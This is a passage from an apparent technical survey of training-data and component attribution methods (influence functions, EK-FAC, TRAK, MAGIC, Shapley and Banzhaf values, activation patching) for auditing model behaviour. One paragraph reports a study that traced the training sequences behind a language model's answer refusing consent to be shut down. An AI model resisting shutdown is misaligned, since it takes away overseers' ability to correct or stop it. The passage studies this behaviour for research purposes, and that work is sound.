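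To test this, Bae and colleagues trained five networks to recognize handwritten digits, removed random training examples one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three alternatives. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
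| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The smaller correlations are imprecise because they come from only 20 removals per network. Still, the estimates tracked the PBRF far better than they tracked retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues see this as a defense of influence functions. Finding mislabeled examples, for instance, does not require an exact prediction of retraining, and they regard the effects of further training as a nuisance. But an auditor's removal claim is about a model that never saw the documents, whereas the PBRF describes a trained model pushed to do worse on them while almost everything else stays the same. Bae and colleagues also found that the linear estimate of the PBRF quickly got worse as they removed more examples.

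### EK-FAC, TRAK and gradient similarity

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) observes that many attribution methods have the same form: a gradient for the outcome, an inverted matrix, and a gradient for the training example. They differ mainly in the matrix they invert.

Gradient similarity leaves out the matrix and multiplies the two gradients directly. A training example scores highly if a training step on it would also move the outcome. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats this as an influence score without the curvature correction, the limit in which curvature no longer matters. The correction gives less weight to directions that change the model broadly and more to those specific to the behavior.

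EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps a detailed approximation of the curvature. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC makes this manageable in three steps:

1. It ignores curvature that links different layers, so that each layer has its own matrix.
2. It approximates each layer's matrix with two much smaller ones, here with a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs.
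3. It takes the main directions of curvature from these small matrices, then measures again how much the gradients vary along each direction.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They fitted the curvature once per model. For each answer of interest, they then calculated one vector, ∇mᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹, and multiplied it by the gradient of each candidate training sequence. Calculating gradients for the whole training corpus would have taken as much compute as training the model, so they searched only a fraction of it, partly by selecting sequences that shared words with the prompt and answer. Sequences outside that fraction have no score, so an audit cannot claim that this search found every influential sequence.

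In one test, the answer was a refusal to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the training sequences with the highest estimated influence merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing." For the largest model, they were related in meaning, and one was a science-fiction scene about a computer named Hal. This is suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the models without these sequences. They checked their estimates against the PBRF and left open how well the PBRF captures training itself. They expected to miss effects such as the formation of complex circuits. They also considered only the multilayer perceptron parameters, which make up most of a language model's weights, and ignored attention.

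TRAK (tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel) treats the trained network as a linear model near its final parameters. To reduce computation, it shortens each gradient by random projection, then builds its matrix from the products of the shortened gradients. The outcome is usually the log-odds of the correct answer, and TRAK averages its results over several trained models. Pan and colleagues note that projection discards information and often makes the scores less accurate.

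Pan and colleagues' own method, DAUNCE, avoids calculating the matrix. It fine-tunes many slightly perturbed copies of a model and uses the covariance between the losses on a training example and a test example as the score. This covariance has approximately the same inverse-matrix form as an influence function. On CIFAR-10, DAUNCE predicted the results of retraining better than TRAK and about as well as EK-FAC. One version needs no access to gradients or parameters, so it works on proprietary models, and they applied it to OpenAI's GPT models.

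### Differentiating through the whole training run

With the random seed fixed, the outcome of training is a function of the example weights z. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC (metagradient-based attribution via ground-truth influence computation) differentiates this function through the whole training run. It needs no Hessian and does not assume that training reached a minimum.

An algorithm called REPLAY goes backward through training, starting from the finished model. At each step, it computes how the outcome would change if the examples in that step had slightly different weights. It also computes how the outcome would change if the model had entered the step in a slightly different state, and carries this result back to the previous step. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all the steps that used it. REPLAY saves memory by reconstructing many of the intermediate states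 instead of storing them all, but this takes extra computation.

| Method | Treatment of curvature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | ignores it | a gradient per training example |
| TRAK | products of compressed gradients | a gradient per training example, for each of several models |
| EK-FAC | layer-by-layer approximation of G | fitting the matrix once, then a gradient per training example |
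| MAGIC | differentiates the actual training steps | 3 to 5 times the cost of training, for each outcome |

Ilyas and Engstrom measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual outcomes of retraining on random subsets. When they removed a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, and existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. The test used a single fixed seed, which is somewhat unfair to TRAK because it averages over training runs. But the differences are very large, and MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, so their scores can't support an effect-size claim without recalibration.

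This accuracy requires changes to training. If a tiny change in an example's weight greatly changes the course of training, the derivative is useless for predicting the effect of removing that example. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore restrict MAGIC to smooth training procedures, in which the derivative changes only gradually. Many standard procedures are not smooth. For their language models, they added a small constant inside a square root in Adam, the algorithm that updates the model's weights, to keep the derivatives from becoming extremely large. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the effect of the data in those steps. An auditor usually receives a model that someone else has trained. If that training was not smooth, MAGIC can analyze only a modified rerun, which may behave differently from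 the original model. The auditor also needs the full training recipe, including the order of the data.

Even with an exact derivative, MAGIC predicts the effect of a removal linearly, so it would also give both duplicate documents a score of zero. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, its predictions became less accurate as they removed more data. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) report that the LDS for a similar image network was 0.91 with 1 percent of the training data removed and 0.78 with 5 percent. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages from children's stories, it stayed above 0.99 at both levels. All these removals were random, though, and Gunn (2026) warns in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that random removals may not represent important cases such as deleting many closely related examples.

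Gunn's alternative also estimates higher-order derivatives. It repeats the training calculation with the example weights shifted in random directions and stores a compressed record of the results. An investigator can later use this record to predict how deleting a chosen set of examples would affect an outcome, without having to choose the outcome in advance. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, but has so far checked that condition only in a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

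MAGIC's scores are also specific to one seed. Averaging them over several seeds would estimate the average effect, but each additional seed would require another full calculation.

### Many outcomes and short windows

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every outcome, which takes a lot of compute when an auditor has hundreds of test answers. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can calculate the scores for any weighted combination of outcomes. SPELL, a method by Chen and colleagues, therefore runs passes for only a small number of combinations and reconstructs the separate scores from the results.

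Using fewer passes lowers accuracy considerably. For 500 test images, 50 passes gave an average LDS of 0.34 and 100 passes gave 0.45, compared with 0.91 for the full 500. The corresponding scores for the language model were 0.39, 0.55 and 0.995. Using the 50 passes on 50 of the images and projecting the rest onto those results gave only 0.22. But an auditor who only wants to explain the *average* log-probability of a fixed set of harmful answers does not need this approximation, because the average is itself a weighted combination, and a single pass gives its exact derivative.

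Long training runs are a harder problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to all 30,518 training steps of a model with 86 million parameters. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each backward step, which compounded until 44.7 percent of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the derivative's growth kept the scores finite but did not make them accurate. The LDS was 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another, and with only 12 test subsets per run, neither was distinguishable from chance.

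Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took a larger, 152-million-parameter model at four points before, during and after it learned the arithmetic task, and attributed only the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. Gradient similarity had an LDS close to zero on the same subsets. On the smaller model, MAGIC's LDS fell to −0.08 when the window grew to 400 steps, but the batches also became smaller, so length may not be the only cause. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which studied related methods but not MAGIC, likewise identifies the length of training and the learning rate as the two factors that govern this kind of error.

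A score from a window supports only a claim about that window, such as "leaving this block of text out of these 100 steps would have raised the loss." The rankings of individual blocks did not carry over to runs with other seeds, batch sizes or optimizers (rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09), but patterns across types of data did. For instance, worked examples of arithmetic were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 percent of blocks.

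The worked examples' helpful and harmful scores nearly canceled, so their average score was close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training for eight passes through the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of random text. These results don't contradict each other, because the deletion covered a much longer period than the windows and the worked examples had the same format as the test. But an auditor who predicted the deletion's effect by adding up the window scores would have been badly wrong.

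### Patching components

Activation patching is the counterpart, for the parts of a trained network, to removing one example. An investigator runs the network on two prompts that differ in some relevant way, such as a harmful request and a harmless version of it. The investigator then repeats one run, replacing a single component's activation with its value from the other run, and records how much the outcome changes. Each component takes at least one additional forward pass, so testing all of them takes a lot of compute in a network with millions of components.

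Attribution patching estimates all of these changes at once with a derivative. If a component's activation is a in one run and a′ in the other, then

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the derivatives for every component. The estimate uses the same linear approximation that influence functions use for the outcome, and it also assumes a small change. It needs no inverse Hessian, because the network's parameters stay fixed.

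Replacing an activation can be a large change, and the linear approximation can then miss most of its effect. Attention heads, for example, convert raw scores into weights between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Suppose that patching moves a raw score from 10 to −10 on a logistic curve. The weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but the curve is nearly flat at 10, so the linear estimate of the fall is only about 0.0009. A component that completely controls the head would therefore look irrelevant.

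Cancellation can also hide a component that affects the outcome both directly and through later components that push the other way. If these effects nearly cancel in the derivative, the estimate is close to zero, even though they may no longer cancel when the component is fully replaced, and the replacement may then have a large effect. Kramár and others at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that saturated attention and cancellation both cause attribution patching to miss important components in language models. They reduced the problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and blocking some paths in the backward pass. They still found attribution patching the best of the fast approximations they compared. It is therefore a reasonable way to choose components for closer study, as long as the auditor does not treat a low score as proof that a component is unimportant.

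Patching the component directly corrects these errors, but only for one component at a time. To detect redundancy between two attention heads, the investigator still has to patch both in the same run.

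## Averaging over combinations with Shapley values, and how the three methods compare

Regression measures a unit's effect with random subsets of the other units present, and influence functions measure it with all the others present. The Shapley value averages a unit's effect over subsets of every size, from none of the other units to all of them. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Researchers now use it to divide credit for a model's behavior among training examples or components.

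### Dividing up the total effect

Suppose an investigator starts with no units and adds them one at a time in random order, noting how much the outcome changes at each step. A unit's Shapley value φᵢ is the average change it causes over all possible orders. Written as a formula,

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|) (sum over all sets S that leave out unit i)

where f(S) is the outcome with only the units in S in place, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that the other units can form. Every set size therefore gets equal weight.

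Only this formula meets four conditions:

- Null player: a unit that never changes the outcome scores zero.
- Symmetry: two units with the same effect on every set of the others get the same score.
- Linearity: if an outcome is the sum of two others, so are its scores.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total effect of all the units, f(all units) − f(no units).

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, one of the papers that brought the Shapley value to training data, list only the first three conditions and argue that these determine the formula up to a constant factor. This is a mistake, because the Banzhaf value, described below, also meets all three. Adding the efficiency condition leaves only the Shapley value.

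It is easy to mistake efficiency for accuracy. The changes along any order add up to the total effect, however strongly the units interact, so the scores do too. This says nothing about what happens when someone removes only some of the units. Three very different pairs of documents have identical Shapley values:

| Pair of documents | f(z) | Shapley value of each | True effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
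| Duplicates | z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half-documents | z₁z₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Independent documents | (z₁ + z₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An auditor who has only the scores can't tell which pair is which.

### Estimating the values for data and components

The exact formula requires all 2ⁿ outcomes, so investigators instead average over a random sample of orders, which is called permutation sampling. With training data, each step in an order needs a new training run, so a single order of the 5,900 examples of bad career advice would take 5,900 runs.

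To save training runs, Ghorbani and Zou stop adding examples in an order once the model performs about as well as one trained on all the data, and they count the remaining effects as zero. This suits accuracy, which levels off as data accumulate, but it can miss late examples whose large effects cancel one another. A variant that needs less compute replaces each retraining with one gradient step on the added example. Scoring groups of examples instead of single ones also reduces the number of runs. In one experiment, they scored the 22 health centers that had supplied the patient records, so each order had only 22 steps.

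To test the method, they mislabeled some examples in three small datasets, then inspected examples from the lowest Shapley value upward. This found the errors with fewer inspections than ranking by leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing each example alone from the full dataset. On two of the three datasets, leave-one-out did about as badly as inspecting at random. In a disease-prediction dataset, removing the most valuable patients first hurt accuracy, and removing the least valuable first improved it. The ranking is informative, but these experiments do not test whether adding the scores gives the right effect sizes.

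In *Neuron Shapley*, the same researchers (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the idea to components, scoring the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They ablated each filter by replacing its output with its average. They removed filters in random order and stopped once the network barely worked. To save more computation, they kept sampling only the filters whose membership in the top 100 was still uncertain. On a smaller network, this cut the number of samples roughly tenfold.

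Ablating the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and ablating 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Ablating 20 random filters did not change accuracy. In a network that classified faces by gender, ablating the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7 to 81.9 percent, with little loss on the original test data.

A third experiment, on adversarial attacks, is closer to a safety audit. The attacks altered images slightly so that Inception-v3 would misclassify them. Ablating 16 filters cut the attacks' success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images from 74 to 67 percent. But Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knew which filters were gone could design new attacks against the modified network. The result therefore supports a removal claim about the original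 attacks, but not the exhaustiveness claim that these filters account for all of the network's vulnerability.

Shapley values give every set size equal weight, which is awkward when scoring network components. Half of the average comes from networks that have lost more than half of their filters, and most of these no longer work. They add almost nothing to a filter's score but still count in the average, so the score can be much smaller than the filter's effect in a working network.

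### Noise between runs and the Banzhaf value

Training noise makes Shapley values hard to reproduce. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) scored 20 CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seeds used in training. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, so both rankings were almost pure noise.

A leave-one-out score is the difference between two outcomes, so noise in either passes straight into it. The Shapley value averages over many outcomes, but it gives a lot of weight to each of the few sets that are almost empty or almost full. The Banzhaf value weights all sets equally:

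βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] (sum over all sets S that leave out unit i)

In Wang and Jia's test, the Banzhaf value's rank correlation between repetitions was 0.856. They also prove that, of all scores that meet the first three conditions, it tolerates the largest worst-case error in the measured outcomes before two clearly different units could swap ranks.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that the Banzhaf value is the coefficient of a linear datamodel fitted without a penalty at an inclusion rate of 0.5. Wang and Jia estimate it with the simple difference of averages that predicted worse than the lasso in Ilyas and colleagues' tests. With this estimator, every training run helps to score every unit, whereas a step in permutation sampling helps to score only one.

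Banzhaf values are stable, but they need not add up to the total effect, and in a large dataset they describe a unit's effect when about half of the other data are missing. Stability also doesn't always make a score more useful. On 13 datasets with deliberately mislabeled examples, Wang and Jia found the errors more accurately with Banzhaf values on eight and with Shapley values on four, and the two methods tied on one.

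### Scores from a single training run

Retraining-based Shapley values describe models trained on many different subsets, not the specific model an auditor has. Wang and colleagues instead calculate scores for one model while it trains. At each training step, the units are the examples in the current batch, and the outcome is how much the step lowers the loss on a chosen test text. By linearity, an example's score for the whole run is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

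Testing every subset of every batch would take too long, so they approximate the change in loss. With learning rate η, example i's score at one step is roughly

η ∇ℓ(test) · ∇ℓᵢ − (η²/2) ∇ℓᵢᵀ H (sum of the gradients in the batch)

where ℓ is the loss and H is the Hessian of the loss on the test text. The cheap version of the method keeps only the part with η. This part has no interactions, so averaging over orders changes nothing, and the score is simply gradient similarity added up over the run. The part with η² reduces the scores of examples that resemble others in the batch, so that copies share the credit.

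For GPT-2 small, the faster version took barely longer than ordinary training, and the full version took about twice as long. The full version gave negative scores to about 16 percent of the training texts. When Wang and colleagues removed these texts and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25 percent fewer steps. This experiment tested the removal of a group by retraining, but it measured general prediction error rather than a specific behavior.

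These scores still predict the effect of a removal poorly. Each step's calculation starts from the weights that the actual run had reached, which already reflect all the earlier data. Suppose the two duplicate documents come up in different batches and the model learns the instructions from whichever it sees first. The earlier document then scores close to 1 and the later one close to 0. The total is right, but removing the earlier document would change nothing, because the model would learn from the later one. The η² correction doesn't help, since it covers only examples in the same batch. Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that methods that follow the training run can give duplicates different scores, but the difference is misleading when the claim is about removal.

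The test text also has to exist before training starts, but an auditor investigating an incident learns which answers matter only after training. Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved intermediate versions of the model.

### Dependence on the optimizer and on preprocessing

The formula above assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers usually train language models with Adam or similar optimizers, which rescale each update using earlier gradients. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values by retraining with SGD and with Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of values. Their conclusion that an example's value depends on the optimizer is plausible, but Wang and Jia found a similarly low correlation between runs that differed only in random seed, so noise may explain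 much of the result.

Ding and colleagues compared single-run scores with contributions measured under Adam. Scores that assumed SGD correlated with the measured contributions at 0.11 in one comparison and 0.74 in another, while scores from a formula adapted to Adam correlated at above 0.99. An auditor who uses single-run scores should therefore use a formula that matches the model's optimizer.

Preprocessing also affects the scores. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, deleted between 1 and 30 percent of the entries in nine complete data tables, then filled or discarded the gaps in 12 standard ways. The choice of treatment changed the rankings from all four scoring methods they tried (two Shapley estimators, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out). In one case, two treatments put only about 66 percent of pairs of examples in the same order, where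 chance would give 50 percent (a Kendall's τ of 0.32). Noise may again account for part of this. But different preprocessing also produces different training data, and so a different outcome function. Scores can therefore change without any error in the estimates, and they apply only to the pipeline that produced them.

### Choosing a set when units duplicate one another

An auditor who can act on only k units will usually take the k with the highest scores. *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2026) studies how far this choice can fall short of the best one. It begins with outcomes that should favor scoring. These outcomes are monotone, meaning that adding a unit never lowers them, and submodular, meaning that a unit never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. Units can therefore be redundant but not complementary.

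Under these conditions, greedy selection, which picks one unit at a time and recalculates the effects after each pick, is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible outcome. Patel and colleagues prove that choosing the k units with the highest Shapley values or leave-one-out scores doesn't guarantee any fixed percentage, even when the scores are exact.

The proof relies on duplicates. For k = 10, take eleven groups of ten interchangeable documents. The first group adds 1 to the outcome if any of its documents is present, and each of the other groups adds 0.99. A document changes the outcome only if it is added before the rest of its group, which happens in a tenth of all orders. The Shapley values are therefore 0.1 in the first group and 0.099 everywhere else. The top ten documents all come from the first group and together produce an outcome of 1, while one document from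 each of ten groups, including the first, would produce 9.91. This gap grows without limit as k increases. Leave-one-out gives every document a score of zero, because nine copies always remain, so selection by these scores is random. Patel and colleagues construct cases in which random selection also does badly.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) concluded that selecting data by Shapley value may be no better than selecting it at random unless the outcome function meets specific constraints.

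Both results are about which units to keep, but an auditor usually wants to know which to delete. With duplicates, the best choices for these two tasks can be opposites. In the example, deleting one document from each of ten groups would change nothing. Deleting the ten documents with the highest Shapley values would eliminate the first group's contribution, the most that ten deletions can achieve.

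Still, Shapley values also fail for deletion in a slightly different example. Suppose one group has eleven copies and contributes 1, and another has ten copies and contributes 0.5. Each copy's Shapley value is 0.091 in the larger group and 0.05 in the smaller one, so the top ten documents all come from the larger group. Their scores add up to 0.91, but deleting them has no effect because one copy remains. Deleting the smaller group would have lowered the outcome by 0.5.

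Patel and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting redundancy. They measure it by the curvature κ:

κ = 1 − (smallest ratio, over all units, of a unit's effect with all the others present to its effect alone)

Curvature is 0 when effects add up and 1 when any unit has an exact duplicate. The top k units then achieve at least the following share of the best outcome:

- by leave-one-out score: 1 − e^(−(1 − κ))
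- by Shapley value: 1 − e^(−(1 − κ)²)

If every unit keeps at least half of its effect when all the others are present, these guarantees are 39 and 22 percent. They are worst cases, and selection may do much better in practice. Patel and colleagues advise removing near-duplicates before scoring, or scoring whole clusters or sources of data. Scoring clusters is safer for an auditor, because a deduplicated list no longer shows how many copies must be removed.

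Complementarity is harder to handle. If groups of documents take effect only once enough members are present, and the number needed varies in ways the investigator can't see, even greedy selection can't guarantee a fixed share of the best possible result. In experiments with two small classifiers, Patel and colleagues found that the largest such effects shrank as the training set grew. This may not hold for a rare dangerous skill, because they measured overall accuracy, and even a large training set may contain only a few documents relevant to that skill.

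### The two documents under every method

The methods differ in how they divide interactions. Write a_T for the coefficient of the term for set T in the first section's expansion:

f(z) = Σ a_T ∏ zᵢ (sum over all sets T, product over the units i in T)

For the duplicates, the coefficient is 1 for each document and −1 for the pair. If T contains m units, each method adds a fixed share of a_T to the score of every unit in T:

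- leave-one-out, or the derivative with all units in place: a_T
- linear datamodel at inclusion rate p: pᵐ⁻¹ a_T
- Shapley value: a_T / m

The Shapley share is the average of the datamodel shares over all inclusion rates from 0 to 1. For the two examples from the first section, the shares give these results, assuming that f also holds for fractional weights:

| Method | Score of each duplicate | Predicted effect of removing both | Score of each half-document | Predicted effect of removing both |
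|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative or leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear datamodel, p = 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear datamodel, p = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| *True effect* | | *1* | | *1* |

The Shapley prediction is exact here only because the removed set is the whole set, and Shapley values always sum to the effect of removing everything (the efficiency property). With a third duplicate, each document comes first in a third of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The predicted effect of removing two is then 2/3, but the true effect is zero because the model can still learn the instructions from the third. If the instructions are instead split into three necessary parts, the prediction is too low. Each part again has a Shapley value of 1/3, but removing any two has an effect of 1.

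| Method | Remove 2 of 3 duplicates | Remove all 3 duplicates | Remove 2 of 3 parts | Remove all 3 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative or leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Linear datamodel, p = 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Linear datamodel, p = 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| *True effect* | *0* | *1* | *1* | *1* |

The datamodel at p = 0.5 was exact for two documents, but for three it is wrong in every column. Leave-one-out correctly predicts that removing two of the duplicates has no effect, but only because it predicts no effect from removing any number of them.

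The shares also show when a Shapley prediction can be trusted. Removing a set of units eliminates every term that involves at least one of them. The Shapley prediction subtracts only the removed units' shares of each term, so it is correct for a term that lies entirely inside or entirely outside the removed set. If the removed units don't interact with anything outside the set, the whole prediction is exact. Two duplicates in a large corpus meet this condition if no other document helps or hinders the model in learning the same instructions. An auditor can't tell from the scores whether the condition holds and would have to establish it separately.

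### What each method can support

None of the three methods establishes a removal claim by itself, but two can support a claim of exhaustiveness if adding a unit can never lower the outcome. In that case, a Shapley value of exactly zero means that the unit has no effect in any combination, because an average of effects that are never negative is zero only if every effect is zero. The same is true of an unpenalized datamodel coefficient, but not of a derivative, which is zero for both duplicates. In practice, auditors have noisy estimates instead of exact zeros, and the assumption that adding a unit never lowers the outcome can fail for harmful behavior, as it did when Paulo and colleagues removed low-influence examples.

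| | Regression on random subsets | Derivatives | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does this unit add, on average, when each other unit is present with probability p? | How does the outcome change if this unit counts slightly less? | What does this unit add, on average, over all orders of adding units? |
| Reference point | Subsets that keep about a share p of the units | The full set | Every set size equally, from empty to full |
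| Cost | Many training runs or ablations, each of which informs every score | One trained model and a gradient per unit, or a few times the cost of training for an exact derivative | One training run or ablation per unit for every sampled order; about 1 to 2 times the cost of training for single-run scores |
| Typical failure | Wrong totals for removals that are rare at rate p | Zero scores for duplicates, double counting of complements | Partial removal of a group of duplicates appears effective |
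| Ranking claim | Yes, for average effects at rate p | Yes, for small changes to the full set, if the derivative is accurate | Yes, for average contributions, if training noise is under control |
| Effect-size claim | As an average at rate p | Near the full set only | As an average over all set sizes |
| Removal claim | Only if the sum is right for that set | Only if the sum is right for that set | Only if the sum is right for that set, as when it has no interactions with other units |
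| Exhaustiveness claim | Only with exact zeros, no penalty and effects that are never negative | No, unless effects add up | Only with exact zeros and effects that are never negative |

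## Testing whether effects add up

A list of scores does not show whether the scored units interact, so an auditor has to measure joint effects. Nobody can measure them all, because the 5,900 examples of bad career advice alone form more than 17 million pairs. Knowing what causes interactions helps an auditor decide which groups to test and how much to remove.

### Documents that overlap or depend on one another

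Near-duplicates are the most familiar cause of redundancy, but documents can be redundant without sharing any wording. Two documents that explain the same step in different words or languages may replace each other as well as two copies would. A search for repeated text will therefore miss some redundant documents.

Complementarity arises when an answer draws on several facts. Heidari and colleagues study an idealized model that answers a question correctly only if its training data included every document that the question requires. Its accuracy over m questions is

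f(z) = (1/m) Σ ∏ zᵢ (sum over the questions, product over the documents that each one requires)

A question that requires k documents adds an interaction among all k of them, and averaging over many questions does not remove it. Suppose an auditor asks 44 questions, each requiring its own pair of documents. Deleting any one of the 88 documents lowers accuracy by 1/44, or about 2.3 percentage points. The 88 individual effects add up to 200 points, but accuracy can fall by at most 100.

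### Thresholds and saturation

Documents can also interact when no two of them are interchangeable and none is essential. Suppose that 11 related documents each give a model a little practice in some harmful behavior, and that the behavior appears if at least 6 of them are in the training data. One document then changes the outcome only if exactly 5 of the other 10 are present. There are 252 ways to choose those 5, so at an inclusion rate of 0.9 the document's average effect is

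252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0015

The eleven effects add up to 0.016, but removing all eleven documents changes the outcome by 1, about 60 times as much. The other methods also get this example wrong:

| Method | Score of each document | Predicted effect of removing 5 | Predicted effect of removing 6 | Predicted effect of removing all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative or leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
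| Linear datamodel, p = 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Linear datamodel, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.23 | 1.48 | 2.71 |
| Shapley value | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| *True effect* | | *0* | *1* | *1* |

The exponential lower bound mentioned earlier, from *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, does not hold here. For removing all eleven documents, it implies an effect of about 14,500 on an outcome that cannot exceed 1. Its proof uses an approximation that works only when the removed documents are a small share of the group.

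Real behavior is often more gradual. Suppose each of the 11 documents adds 2 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, so that the log-odds are 2k − 11 when k documents are present. With all 11 present, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.99998, and removing one document lowers it by only about 0.0001. Eleven such effects add up to about 0.001, but removing all 11 documents lowers the probability almost to 0. On the log-odds scale, each document has an effect of 2 regardless of which others are present, and the sum of 22 exactly matches the effect of removing all 11. This difference between the two scales illustrates the paper's earlier point about S-shaped curves.

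Using log-odds does not make the effects of duplicate documents add up. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions with probability 0.99 if it has seen either or both of two duplicates, and with probability 0.01 if it has seen neither. The log-odds are 4.6 with one or both documents and −4.6 with neither, so the interaction is 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6 = −9.2. No other scale would help, because the three equal outcomes stay equal after any transformation, while an additive model needs the second document to add as much as the first. Rescaling doesn't work for two half-documents either. It can remove a nonlinearity in the combined effect of all the documents, but not an overlap between particular ones.

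### Later layers that compensate

Components of a network also interact because later ones take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so ablating one component can change what others do. When the change offsets part of the damage, researchers call it self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that score. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. The model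 was trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes more than making up for the head's lost contribution. Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from normalization, a step that divides the network's combined output by its overall size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the combined output, so dividing by its size leaves the other components' contributions larger. Normalization can therefore make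 two components interact even if neither uses the other's output.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has one simple explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the strength λ of the signal in these core neurons and measured how much later neurons and similar units contributed to the judgment. For 68 of the 81 later units, the contribution changed with λ along a sloping line:

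contribution = a + γλ

The slope γ was negative for 52 units, meaning they contributed more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation that was checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's study, though that study used different tasks and components.

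A straight line in λ does not mean that effects add up. A later unit contributes a + γ when the core signal is intact (λ = 1) and a when it is removed (λ = 0), so the unit's effect depends on the core, and γ is the interaction between them. A negative γ is a form of redundancy. Ahmad and colleagues chose units linked to words for truth and falsehood, so their results don't show how common such units are in the whole network.

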